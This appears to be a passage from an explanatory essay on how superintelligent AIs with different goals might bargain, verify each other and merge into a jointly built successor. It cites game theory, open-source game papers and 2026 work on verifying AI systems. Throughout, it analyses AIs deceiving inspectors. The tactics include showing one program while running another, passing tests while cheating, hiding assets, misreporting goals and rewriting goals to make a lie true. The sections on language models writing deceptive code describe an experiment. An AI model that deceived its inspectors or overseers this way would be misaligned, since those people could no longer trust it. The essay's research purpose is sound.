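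A robot that maximizes a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r be Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Whatever the color, Bob gets everything if r is below 1/3, they share if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so it could choose based on the color, but Alice would still never get more than half. At exactly 2/3, Bob would never get more than half, so no fixed weights give both of them 27.

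The solution is to let the weights change. A Pareto-optimal policy still maximizes a weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities, as long as the robot calculates each person's expected utility from that person's own beliefs. Alice's expected utility has a part for a red cake, which counts for 90%, and a part for a green one, which counts for 10%. Bob's has the same two parts with the percentages reversed. The robot can choose separately for each color, so it maximizes the whole sum by maximizing the red part and the green part separately. Critch and Russell prove that, after any series of observations, a Pareto-optimal robot must maximize

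w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that Alice and Bob had given to those observations, and E₁ and E₂ are their expected utilities from what the robot does next.

Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If they had held the same beliefs, both weights would have changed by the same factor, and Harsanyi's fixed weights would have been enough.

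Dai's AIs could merge on these terms. Their successor would try both combinations and use what it found to benefit whichever parent had guessed right. Each parent could still expect 2.7 by its own beliefs.

### How one side's values can dwindle

A merger between AIs with different priors therefore contains a bet, even if nobody mentions it. The bet continues for as long as the successor observes things that the original AIs disagreed about.

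Even a small disagreement about probabilities can quickly make the weights very unequal. Suppose the paperclip AI thinks that some event happens 60% of the time, the thumbtack AI thinks 50%, and they start with equal weights. If the successor checks 100 cases and the event happened in 60, the paperclip AI's weight becomes about 7.5 times the thumbtack AI's. After 1,000 cases, 600 of them with the event, it is more than 500 million times as large.

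The effect on the thumbtacks depends on the parents' utility functions. If both parents have logarithmic utility, the successor divides its unused matter in proportion to the weights. The thumbtack AI's share falls from half to about 12% after 100 cases, and to almost nothing after 1,000. Linear utility with uniform matter is worse for the thumbtack AI, because the parent with more than half the weight gets everything. The first observation to which the parents gave different probabilities would determine which parent that is.

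Each parent accepts this because it expects the other's share to shrink. If an AI especially feared ending up with nothing, its utility function would fall steeply near zero, and the best policy would involve smaller bets. Smaller bets make losing everything less likely, but the losing side's share still shrinks.

Critch also offers a stranger interpretation, in which the successor behaves as if it were unsure which parent is right about both the facts and what is worth pursuing. Evidence that Alice predicted well then also counts as evidence that her goals are the correct ones. Mixing facts and values like this usually looks like a mistake. Critch suggests that a person who made decisions this way might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question.

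The theorem assumes that both sides know each other's beliefs and still don't want to change their own. If Alice knew that Bob had already seen the cake, she would change her mind instead of betting against him. Critch suggests that one side might give up some of its weight in return for the other's information. MIRI, the research institute where he worked, lists this as an open problem because it isn't clear how such trades would work in practice.

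Either side may also lie about its beliefs. Suppose Alice pretends to think that red and green are equally likely. She can then claim that the bet is worth only 15 to her, less than the 20 she would get from an even split, and ask for better terms. For example, if the cake is green, the robot could toss a coin to decide whether Bob gets all of it or they share it. Bob still expects 22.5, more than he would get from an even split, so he has a reason to agree. Compared with the honest bet, Alice's true expectation rises by 1 to 28, and Bob's falls by 4.5.

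### Merging without updating

When a reader raised Critch's result in 2019, Dai replied that AIs able to merge would use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that two AIs that follow such a procedure can merge into one that follows it too. Dai suspected that updateless decision theory already has this property and that Critch's argument would then not apply to it, but hadn't given the question much thought.

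An updateless agent never revises its probabilities, so its prior works like a measure of how much it cares about each possible world. When two such agents merge, their successor can add up what each cares about, using fixed weights. A result from Critch and Russell supports this. They show that a policy is Pareto-optimal for two parties exactly when it is the best policy for some single agent who starts out unsure which party's world it is in.

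But the best policy is the same as before, so an updateless robot with equal weights would still give Alice the whole cake if it was red. Dai's reply seems to show that the successor can be the same kind of agent as its parents, with a goal that never changes, but that doesn't protect the losing side's share.

Dai also left aside logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that an agent could work out by thinking, such as distant digits of pi. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* shows why this is hard. In its story, the millionth digit of pi is odd, so a paperclip maximizer controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, a staples maximizer would have controlled one that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The staples maximizer now asks for control, because before either of them knew the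 digit, both would have wanted to agree to swap. Each would then have had an even chance of 10²⁰ of its product instead of an even chance of 10¹⁰.

The paperclip maximizer could object that the digit could never have been even. Two merging AIs would have to decide how much of their mathematical knowledge to ignore when they set their weights. They might not agree on that either, since an AI that already knows which side the answer favors has little reason to bargain as if it didn't.

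## How could each side check what the other becomes?

In a merger, each AI gives up everything it owns in return for what a new machine will do later. Before agreeing, the paperclip AI needs to know the thumbtack AI's present goals, because the terms of the deal depend on them. It also needs to know that the new machine's code pursues the compromise utility function, and that the thumbtack AI is handing over all its assets and not keeping a fleet in reserve.

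### Why showing source code proves little

An AI can't prove its goals just by handing over source code, because it could hand over code other than what it is running. The paperclip AI could ask to attach its own instruments to the thumbtack AI's processors, copy the memory and work out what program is running. But the thumbtack AI could feed the instruments false readings, or change the memory after the inspection. If the thumbtack AI runs on millions of computers, there may be no single place to inspect. The paperclip AI may also have to run the thumbtack AI's code to understand it, which is dangerous if the code is designed to attack whoever runs it.

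Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices in which neither player could do better by changing only their own choice.

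In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study games in which programs choose the players' moves and each program gets some information about the other. A player has what they call undetectable deviations if it can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but does whatever the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can do this, the programs can reach only outcomes that were already equilibria of the ordinary game (leaving aside players who choose their programs at random). In the prisoner's dilemma, that means both defect. An AI that can show one program and run another has undetectable deviations, so its rival should treat the program it shows as no evidence of what it will run.

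Testing has a similar weakness. Suppose the paperclip AI watches the thumbtack AI in a million test situations. If the thumbtack AI can tell a test from the real handover, it can pass every test and still cheat.

### Building a machine that both can watch

Tim Freeman, a contributor to the SL4 mailing list, suggested a way for AI A to prove to AI B what code it runs. A and B together build a new machine to replace A, and both watch to make sure it runs the source code A has promised. A then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down. B knows what code its new counterpart is running because B saw it installed.

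Dai noticed that a small change turns this into a merger. If B also shuts down and gives its resources to the new machine, the machine replaces both of them. The whole process has four steps:

1. The AIs exchange proposals until they agree on a program for the successor.
2. Each AI checks that the program does what they agreed.
3. They build the successor together, and each monitors the work.
4. They transfer their assets to it and shut down.

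The second step is easier than inspecting an existing AI because the parents can design the program to be easy to check. They could write the program along with a formal proof that it meets a specification, then use a proof checker to confirm every step. Proof checkers have bugs. Tristan Stérin used an AI model to look for them and found seven ways to make Rocq, a well-known checker, accept a proof of a false theorem. But each parent can bring its own checker, and checkers written by two alien civilizations are unlikely to share a bug.

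A harder problem is that a proof shows only that the successor's program matches its specification. If the specification counts a speck of bent metal as a paperclip, the successor could follow it perfectly and produce nothing the paperclip AI wanted. Each parent therefore has to check the definitions in the specification as well as the proof.

Dai's design protects whichever AI transfers its assets first in the fourth step. If only one parent transfers, the successor is programmed to act exactly as that parent would have, and it carries out the compromise only if both transfer. Suppose the AIs have agreed on Nash's split of 58 and 42 units, and the paperclip AI transfers its assets while the thumbtack AI keeps its own. The thumbtack AI would then face a successor that fights for paperclips with everything the paperclip AI had. It could expect 32 units from that war instead of 42 from the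 deal, so it has no reason to hold back. The paperclip AI could still expect its 48 units from war, so it loses nothing by going first.

This works if the thumbtack AI either transfers everything or visibly refuses, but not if it transfers most of its assets and hides the rest. If it hides 10 units of matter and the successor divides the other 90 in the agreed proportions, the thumbtack AI ends up with 47.8 units (37.8 from the successor plus the hidden 10) and the paperclip side gets 52.2. The parents could tell the successor to keep searching and to subtract whatever it finds from the cheater's share. That would deter an AI that expected the successor to find the reserve before running out of matter to reallocate. A hidden fleet is more dangerous than hidden matter because its owner could use it to attack the successor.

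### A construction service for the prisoner's dilemma

When Dai described this process on LessWrong, Slepnev asked for a version simple enough to program as a tournament. Dai replied with a model in which the players can use a trusted construction service. Each player gives the service a string of text, and the service builds one machine for each different string, using the string as the machine's program. Each player then decides whether to transfer their resources to a machine. If they do, the machine makes their moves for them. Finally, the machines and any players who kept their resources play the prisoner's dilemma.

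In the cooperative equilibrium, both players submit the same program and transfer their resources to the one machine that results. The program cooperates if both have done this, and each player gets 3. If one of them submits a different string or keeps their resources, the machine defects and that player can get at most 1, so neither player can do better by changing only their own choices.

The service doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the players still have to agree on a program. If each player expects the other to keep their resources and defect, neither can do better than to defect too.

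Dai conjectured that merging lets AIs enforce exactly the same agreements as reading each other's source code would. Slepnev and another reader tested this with a simpler game, in which each player submits a joint plan and a fallback. If both submit the same plan, a machine carries it out. Otherwise, each player plays their fallback. They concluded that the players can enforce any plan that gives each of them at least their security level, which is the most a player can guarantee themselves whatever the other does. A player who rejects the plan gains nothing, since the other's fallback can hold them to that level. Players who submit programs that read each other's source code can reach the same outcomes.

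Some of these outcomes are very unequal. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee themselves 1 by defecting, so the players could enforce a plan in which one always cooperates and the other defects half the time. This gives the first player 1.5 on average and the second player 4. For the AIs with 100 units, if war is the worst that each can do to the other, they could enforce any split that gives the paperclip AI between 48 and 68 units. Joint construction makes a deal binding, but the AIs still have to bargain over which deal to make.

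### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists had already studied programs that read each other. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a set of programs that can read each other, where no player could do better by changing only their own program. In episode 49 of the AI research podcast AXRP (2026), Caspar Oesterheld explains that a program can use the other's code in any way. For example, it could cooperate only if the fifth character of that code is an "a", although there would be no reason to submit such a program.

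The simplest working program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee published this idea in 1984 and Howard in 1988, well before Tennenholtz. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player writes the program in C++ and the other writes it in Python, the two versions will defect against each other. AIs from different galaxies would be unlikely to have identical code.

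*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that can cooperate without being identical. Such a program searches for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it. A later version, DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches only for proofs up to a certain length. If its proof system proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

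Two DupocBots can cooperate when they meet, though this is less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, which seems to depend on the other finding a proof first. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, resolves this circularity. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the theorem implies that the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both DupocBots cooperate. If it has a proof, both programs will find the proof and cooperate, so the statement is true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length shows that the programs will find this proof if they search far enough.

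Not all reasonable-looking programs work together. CupodBot does the reverse of DupocBot and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues used a symmetry to work out what happens when the two meet. If you swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code, you get CupodBot, so the two must make opposite choices. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must defect while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing.

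Programs can also simulate each other, but two programs that each simulate the other may never finish. The usual solution is for each program to cooperate outright with some small probability, and otherwise to simulate the other and copy its action. Eventually one of the nested simulations cooperates outright, and the chain ends. With three players, though, each simulation starts almost two new ones on average, so their number keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) adds that even with two players, simulation can't enforce every outcome Tennenholtz showed to be possible.

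Joint construction avoids these difficulties because the parents agree beforehand on a single program that acts for both sides. Programs that read each other would be more useful to AIs that wanted to keep a border. Each could put its forces under a program that keeps the peace as long as the other side's program does. But the AIs would still have to verify that those programs actually controlled the forces, perhaps by building the machines together.

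### Language models that read each other's code

Language models can already write and read programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84% of the time when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

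In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other and revised them over ten rounds after seeing the opponent's previous code. Some copies had instructions to cooperate without deceiving anyone, some to deceive where it helped, and some only to maximize their score. The deceptive players wrote code meant to mislead their opponents, but did not do much better than them. The programs examined each other's code most in the first round, and after that relied more on how the opponent had played.

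Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then modeled a population in which the more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative type or the deceptive type. In a more complicated coin-collecting game, the pure score-maximizers took over. Being able to read an opponent's code therefore didn't reliably lead to cooperation.

A 12% error rate would be far too high for an AI deciding whether to hand over a galaxy, although o4-mini is an old model and superintelligences should do much better. A more basic limitation is that the programs in these games always saw the code their opponents actually ran. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information programs had about each other in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma. With more information, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and more emerged when successful programs spread.

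### Goals that nobody can read

Even genuine code may not reveal what an AI wants. One skeptic compared AIs reading each other's source code to humans trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. If the thumbtack AI is a huge neural network, the paperclip AI might know every number in the network and still not know whether the other AI wants thumbtacks. For this reason, Ngo doubted that joint construction would help such AIs.

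One reply is that each AI could build a representative, a much simpler program that pursues its owner's goals and is designed to be easy to understand. The representatives would read each other, negotiate and report only the result, so the AIs wouldn't have to read each other. Each owner has a reason to make its representative readable, because others won't make deals with a program they can't understand. Even humans could use such representatives, though nobody can read human goals directly.

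A critic answered that an AI could send a representative that doesn't know its owner's real goals, use it to win as many concessions as possible, and then break the deal. Representatives alone don't prevent this. But if the deal takes effect only after both AIs have transferred all their assets, nobody is left to break it.

Joint construction also limits what an AI can gain by lying about its goals, because the successor will pursue the goals its parents stated. If an AI that wants thumbtacks claims to want staples, it will get staples. It has more to gain by lying about how much it values each additional thumbtack. Under Nash's solution, a thumbtack AI whose utility is the square root of its units could gain about 11.5 units by claiming its utility is linear.

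### Adopting the goals you claimed

Ngo pointed out that an AI could go further and make the lie true. In his example, an AI says it should get more cake because it becomes very angry without it. The claim may start as a lie, but the AI could then use joint construction to replace itself with a version that does become angry. The other side would watch the construction, confirm the new goals and conclude that the AI had them all along.

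The thumbtack AI could do the same. If its utility is the square root of its units, it wants those extra 11.5 units, so its original goals give it a reason to rewrite itself to have linear utility. Even an honest inspection of its present goals can't prevent this, because it would correctly find that the AI's utility is now linear.

Dai replied that the deal should depend on each AI's original goals, not on the goals it reports or the goals an inspector finds in it. The two sides should work out each other's original goals, perhaps from records of how each AI was trained. Dai thought a superintelligence could probably make a good guess from what it knew of history and from its own simulations.

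Ngo doubted this. As AIs become better at detecting deception, they also become better at deceiving. An AI's behavior when it was less intelligent might be better evidence, but it would be hard to tell whether its goals had since changed or it had just learned to hide them. Dai's suggestion is also harder to apply to AIs from different galaxies than to AIs from the same planet, because the thumbtack AI would have to supply most of its own records and could have forged them long before the meeting.

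Another participant suggested that AIs might develop ways to reveal their inner workings verifiably, but only to an AI that does the same. Both could do better if neither could deceive the other. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar during the Cold War, when they deliberately left some of each other's spies alone. If a flock of geese set off a radar warning, a spy in the other country could report that no attack was under way. Mutual disclosure would help with an AI that misreports its present goals, but not with one that changed its goals before disclosing anything.

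The AIs could also choose a bargaining rule that gives them less reason to lie. If they divide uniform matter according to the odds of victory, the thumbtack AI gets 40 units whether its utility is linear or a square root, so it gains nothing by claiming or adopting the other kind. It would still have reason to exaggerate its strength, but strength consists partly of ships and weapons, which may be easier to inspect than goals.

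### What people can verify in 2026

People have begun to work on much simpler versions of these problems. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could check claims about AI systems without getting full access to them. FAR.AI, an AI safety organization that helped to host the meeting, describes several methods in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026):

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
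|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | A chip certifies which code and model it has loaded | Inspectors must trust the chip's maker, and physical attacks may defeat it |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A cryptographic proof shows that a computation took place, without revealing the model | Producing the proof has been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model |
| Recomputation | An inspector runs the same inputs again and compares the outputs | Small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change the outputs |
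| Analog sensors | Power use and other physical signals show roughly what a data center is doing | The picture is coarse |

Researchers have made zero-knowledge proofs much faster in the past two years, and real-time proofs for the largest models may become possible in the coming years. Roy Rinberg presented a prototype that overcomes inconsistent outputs in recomputation. But current confidential computing is generally unsuitable for the largest models, and many of these methods are not ready for use at scale.

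Most of this work concerns which model is running or how much computation it uses, rather than its goals. It would help the paperclip AI confirm that the successor runs the agreed code, but it wouldn't reveal the thumbtack AI's goals. *AViD Workshop 2026* also mentions cryptographic proofs that a computer has erased its memory. A similar proof might let a parent show that it had shut down on a particular machine, but not that it had no copies elsewhere.

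Two AIs from different galaxies have no chip maker that both trust. They could build the chips together, or they could check each other's chips by timing them. One proposal is to send the other side a program that takes 10 seconds on a genuine chip of a known design, but at least 20 seconds on any machine that imitates the chip. If the correct answer comes back after 10.5 seconds, the program probably ran on the genuine chip. The inspector has to know how chips of that design work and how fast the best imitation could be, neither of which is easy to know about an alien civilization.

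The inspector also has to know exactly where the chip is. An imitation that takes 10 seconds longer can make up the time by being five light-seconds closer, because the signal then takes five seconds less in each direction.

### Inspecting a domain light-years across

The AIs might build a successor at their border in a few days, but handing their domains over to it would take far longer. An early reader of Dai's proposal objected that replacing an AI might be infeasible if light takes too long to cross the distances involved.

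Suppose the thumbtack AI's domain stretches 1,000 light-years back from the border. An inspection ship traveling at half the speed of light would take 2,000 years to reach the far side, and its report would take another 1,000 years to return. The report would then be 1,000 years out of date, and the thumbtack AI could easily have built a fleet in that time. An order to hand over the far side would also take 1,000 years to arrive, and the paperclip AI would wait another 1,000 years for confirmation.

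The edge of an expanding domain is even harder to reach. If a probe is 1,000 light-years away and moving outward at 99% of the speed of light, a radio signal gains only one light-year on it every 100 years. The signal takes 100,000 years to catch up, and the copy of the AI on board may no longer have the same goals by then.

Random inspections would reduce the work. If the thumbtack AI is cheating at a tenth of its sites, the paperclip AI has about a 99% chance of finding at least one violation by inspecting 44 sites at random. But it can pick only from sites it knows about, so it would miss a fleet hidden between stars.

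The AIs could also merge in stages. They might first give the successor equal amounts of matter on each side of the border, then matching regions further in, with inspectors from both original AIs present. If one AI stopped cooperating, the other would have handed over only slightly more. But some assets are hard to divide this way, and the original AIs would still control the far regions for thousands of years during the merger.

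An AI that expected to meet others could give every colony standing orders to obey a properly verified successor. This would avoid a round of negotiation with each colony, but would also give rivals a reason to forge a successor's credentials. An AI it met still couldn't check whether distant colonies had such orders or would follow them. Two AIs with large domains might therefore merge only the regions near the border that both can inspect, and rely on a treaty for the rest.

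## Would a much stronger AI bother to merge?

Suppose the paperclip AI's chance of winning a war is 99% instead of 60%, and war would still destroy 20 of the 100 units. The paperclip AI then expects 0.99 × 80 = 79.2 units from fighting, and the thumbtack AI expects 0.8. These add up to 80, just as they did at 60-40, so peace still saves 20 units. If the AIs divide the saving equally, the thumbtack AI gets 10.8 units, more than thirteen times what it expects from a war.

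As with Fearon's bargaining range, the odds of winning don't affect the saving from avoiding war. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) adds that a state keeps the whole saving if it offers its rival just enough to prevent a war, so it should prefer making that offer to fighting, however much it has to concede.

### When war is cheap

Inequality matters mainly because a lopsided war is likely to be short and destroy little. If the war would destroy only half a unit, fighting is worth about 98.5 units to the paperclip AI and 1 unit to the thumbtack AI. The paperclip AI can then gain at most half a unit from a deal, or a quarter of a unit if they split the saving equally. If verification uses up more than half a unit, at least one of them would do better by fighting. Verification also takes nearly as many resources when the other side is small, because the paperclip AI still has to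 check every line of the successor's program.

In a merger, a dominant AI also risks far more than it can gain. At 60-40, with a war that destroys 20 units, the paperclip AI expects 48 units from fighting and 58 from merging. It should merge even if there is a 17% chance that a flaw in the successor leaves it with nothing. At 99-1, with the less destructive war, it should refuse if that chance is above about 0.25%.

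The AIs have more to gain from merging if their goals are partly compatible. Tomasik, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagines a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wildlife, and people who want to prevent animal suffering. Some of the ecologists might care more about the diversity of species than the number of animals, or be satisfied with lifelike robots, so a compromise could give both groups most of what they want. Paperclip and thumbtack AIs have less to gain. Even if half the matter is better for making paperclips and the other half for thumbtacks, a paperclip AI with a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed nothing could expect 148.5 paperclips from fighting. No deal that the thumbtack AI would accept could raise this by more than 0.75.

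A weak AI can also make itself expensive to conquer. Luke Perrin, a reader of Scott Alexander's story *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017), compared weak AIs that could destroy nothing, only their own resources, or nearly everything. Suppose the paperclip AI holds 99 units and is certain to win, while the thumbtack AI holds 1. Nash's solution then gives these results, with the paperclip AI's share first:

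| What the thumbtack AI can destroy before it loses | Result of war | Result of a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |
| Its own unit | 99, 0 | 99.5, 0.5 |
| Its own unit and 99% of the paperclip AI's | 1, 0 | 50.5, 49.5 |

The stronger AI could also leave its neighbor alone. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilizations, argues that a civilization with no reason to fear retaliation has little need to destroy others. That is plausible for a civilization that already has all the resources it wants, but an AI with linear utility values each additional unit of matter as much as the first, so it would still have a reason to take its neighbor's.

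Guarding against even a weak neighbor can take a lot of resources. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. Eisenhower wondered whether the country's duty to future generations might then require it to start a war at the best available moment. Similarly, if the paperclip AI had to use 2 units to guard its border, it would rather fight a war that destroyed half a unit. It would prefer a merger to that war only if it lost less than half a unit by merging.

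### Deals that the stronger side can break

Even when a deal would benefit both sides, the stronger one may not keep it. In 2019 a reader suggested to Dai that rivals who agreed about who would win would always find a way to avoid war. Dai replied with an example in which country A would conquer country B with probability 0.9, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. If they could enforce agreements, they could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. Without enforcement, A would attack if it lost the roll. A would then have a 0.9 chance of winning the roll and, if it lost, a 0.9 chance of winning the war, which raises its overall chance of victory from 0.9 to 0.99.

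B could instead surrender in return for a payment that makes up for its lost 10% chance. But after taking over B, A could seize the payment too. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to disarm if it loses the roll, and rolling the die would not resolve the conflict.

Sometimes the weaker side can't make a credible promise because it expects to become stronger. Suppose war would destroy 20 of the 100 units and the thumbtack AI's chance of winning is about to rise from 40% to 70%. It will then be able to demand at least 0.7 × 80 = 56 units, leaving the paperclip AI with 44 at most. The paperclip AI does better by fighting now, which gives it an expected 0.6 × 80 = 48 units. The thumbtack AI would be willing to promise to keep its demands low, since it can expect only 32 units from a war now, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

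Powell shows that this can lead to war whenever power shifts by more than peace would save. If both sides care mainly about the long run and war destroys 20% of everything, the weaker side's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys only 0.5%, a rise of about half a percentage point is enough. A dominant AI might therefore attack a neighbor whose chance of winning was about to rise from 1% to 2%.

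Surprise attacks have a similar logic, since a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose that attacking first adds 15 percentage points to either AI's chance of winning. The paperclip AI can then expect 0.75 × 80 = 60 units from a surprise attack, and the thumbtack AI can expect 0.55 × 80 = 44. These add up to 104, so no split of 100 units gives both AIs that much.

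Powell's argument assumes that the rivals can't bind themselves to a future division, but joint construction would let them. The growing thumbtack AI could accept 42 units now and hand over its assets, so no stronger thumbtack AI would exist later to ask for more. Similarly, Dai's two countries could hand over their armies before rolling the die.

This works once the handover is complete, but over large domains the handover could take thousands of years. Until the successor and the weaker AI can together defeat the stronger AI, the stronger AI can change its mind and take everything back. Suppose both AIs have always transferred the same fraction of their assets, the side with more matter wins any fight, and the weaker AI would fight alongside the successor. If the paperclip AI starts with 60 units of matter and the thumbtack AI with 40, the successor and the thumbtack AI can win after each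 parent has transferred a sixth of its assets. If the parents start with 99 and 1, they can win only after each parent has transferred almost half.

The size of each step also matters. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. As long as each small piece of territory shifts power only a little, the states never fight. The side making demands asks for a little more each time, always the most the other will accept. But gaining a mountain pass or a river can make a state's power jump. In Powell's version, where war might destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points to make war certain. Two merging AIs would therefore be wise not to transfer a main fleet or a decisive weapon in a single step.

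### How evenly matched would they be?

In *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, a newly built AI assumes that any superintelligence even a few days older would have "an invincible advantage". One reader thought this overestimated the value of a head start. An AI's power may grow explosively while it improves its own software and takes over its surroundings, but after that it can grow only as fast as the AI reaches new stars. The reader expected an AI's location relative to resources and rivals to matter much more than its age.

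Limits on technology would also reduce the advantage of age. The podcast host Rob Wiblin describes an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge of a war between two civilizations that each control a galaxy. Millidge assumes that both have already invented everything useful. If that is right, a billion-year-old AI has no better weapons than a ten-million-year-old one. Nobody knows how long it takes to reach such limits, but AIs from different galaxies would usually have millions of years to reach them before they met.

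The AIs could still have domains of very different sizes. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, Olson (2016) works out where the boundary forms between two expanding civilizations that don't want to share resources or fight over them. The boundary's position depends on how fast they expand, how far apart they began and when each started.

Suppose two AIs start a billion light-years apart and both expand at half the speed of light, roughly ignoring the expansion of the universe. If one has a head start of 100 million years, it will have spread 525 million light-years when they meet, and the other 475 million. The older AI then has about 35% more space. With a head start of a billion years, the distances are 750 million and 250 million light-years, and the older AI has 27 times as much space. A billion years is less than a tenth of the age of the universe,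 so a mismatch like this wouldn't be surprising.

But the older AI couldn't use most of that advantage at the border for millions of years. News of the meeting would take 5 million years to reach a fleet 5 million light-years away, and at half the speed of light the fleet would need another 10 million years to arrive. For the first 15 million years, each AI would have only the forces within about 5 million light-years of the border, and those might be roughly equal. Some of the older AI's colonies might never hear about the war, because the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off contact between distant regions. This limit is the subject of Olson's *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022).

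In Millidge's analysis, distance also favors the defender. Wiblin explains that an attacker in the Andromeda galaxy could focus the light of many stars into a laser and destroy a planet in the Milky Way without warning. The attacker would see its target as it was 2.5 million years earlier, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. Planets and stars move predictably enough to be hit anyway, but a habitat that changes course at random could be almost anywhere by then.

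Missiles could steer toward such a habitat. But at 90% of the speed of light, they would arrive about a quarter of a million years after the light from their launch, so there might be plenty of warning. The defender would only have to push each missile slightly off course, which takes far less energy than launching one. Invasion ships would have to slow down before they arrived, and their exhaust would be visible for thousands of years.

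Another reader of Alexander's story expected attack to remain easier than defense, as it is with nuclear missiles today. *MAD with Aliens?* also assumes that no defense works every time. These views are compatible with Millidge's, since a galaxy may be easy to devastate but still very hard to conquer. Millidge's conclusion also depends on distance, and is more convincing when the border runs through the empty space between galaxies than when it runs through the middle of one.

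If defense is this strong, the alternative to a merger may be an uneasy peace rather than war. Wiblin says that even a pure paperclip maximizer would end up with more paperclips by staying at home than by invading its neighbors. Each galaxy would then belong to whoever settled it first. A weak AI would be fairly safe, but a strong one would have less to gain from merging with it.

A merger would save resources mainly on defense. A careful defender would take its stars apart and spread the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, which is less efficient than collecting energy around the stars. If this wasted 2% of each AI's resources, merging could save up to that 2%. It would save less if the AIs had to stay dispersed because of other neighbors.

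### Generosity as insurance

Alexander has suggested that strong AIs have a reason to be generous, because each of them might have been the weak one. His story *The Demiurge's Older Brother*, written about five years before he reposted it in 2017, already contains the phrase "values handshake". In it, a new AI concludes that it is almost certainly not the first superintelligence in the universe. It plans to build weapons terrible enough to win some concessions from an older one, and simulates its imagined rival to negotiate a surrender in advance. The simulated rival replies that it is scared too, because when it first woke up it couldn't know that it was the oldest.

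The older AI offers a simple model. Two civilizations a thousand light-years apart are at about the same stage of development. A new AI in one of them may be the first, or the other civilization may have built an AI within the past thousand years that hasn't reached it yet. If the stronger AI always destroys the weaker, each has a 50% chance of being wiped out. Both would prefer an agreement that the stronger will protect the weaker's values when this isn't too inconvenient. The stronger could do this by merging with the weaker or by leaving it alone in its own star system.

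In *The Hour I First Believed*, Alexander connects this idea to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. God tosses a coin. If it lands heads, God asks you for $5. If it lands tails, God gives you $1 million, but only if you would have paid the $5 after heads. The coin has landed heads, so paying now gets you nothing. Yet before the toss, a person who would pay could expect to gain about $500,000. Alexander suggests that powerful AIs might reason the same way and give weak AIs' values extra weight, because this would have helped them if they had been weak.

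An agreement that the stronger AI will leave some resources to the weaker is a form of insurance, which is of no use to an AI whose utility is linear in resources. Suppose each AI has an even chance of being the stronger, and the stronger could take all 100 units of resources without a fight. If they agree that the stronger will leave 10 units to the weaker, each still expects 50 units. If each AI's utility were instead the square root of its resources, the agreement would raise its expected utility from 5 to about 6.3. AIs with linear utility would agree only to transfers that create more value than they take, for example by avoiding a war or by giving the weaker AI matter that suits its product better.

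A reader of the story objected that an AI doesn't need to bargain over possibilities it already knows are false. The reader was criticizing the story's further demand that AIs spare any civilization that might later build a superintelligence, but the objection also applies to an AI that has discovered it is the stronger one. A partial answer is that, in the story, the new AI makes its commitment within moments of waking up, before it knows how strong it will be.

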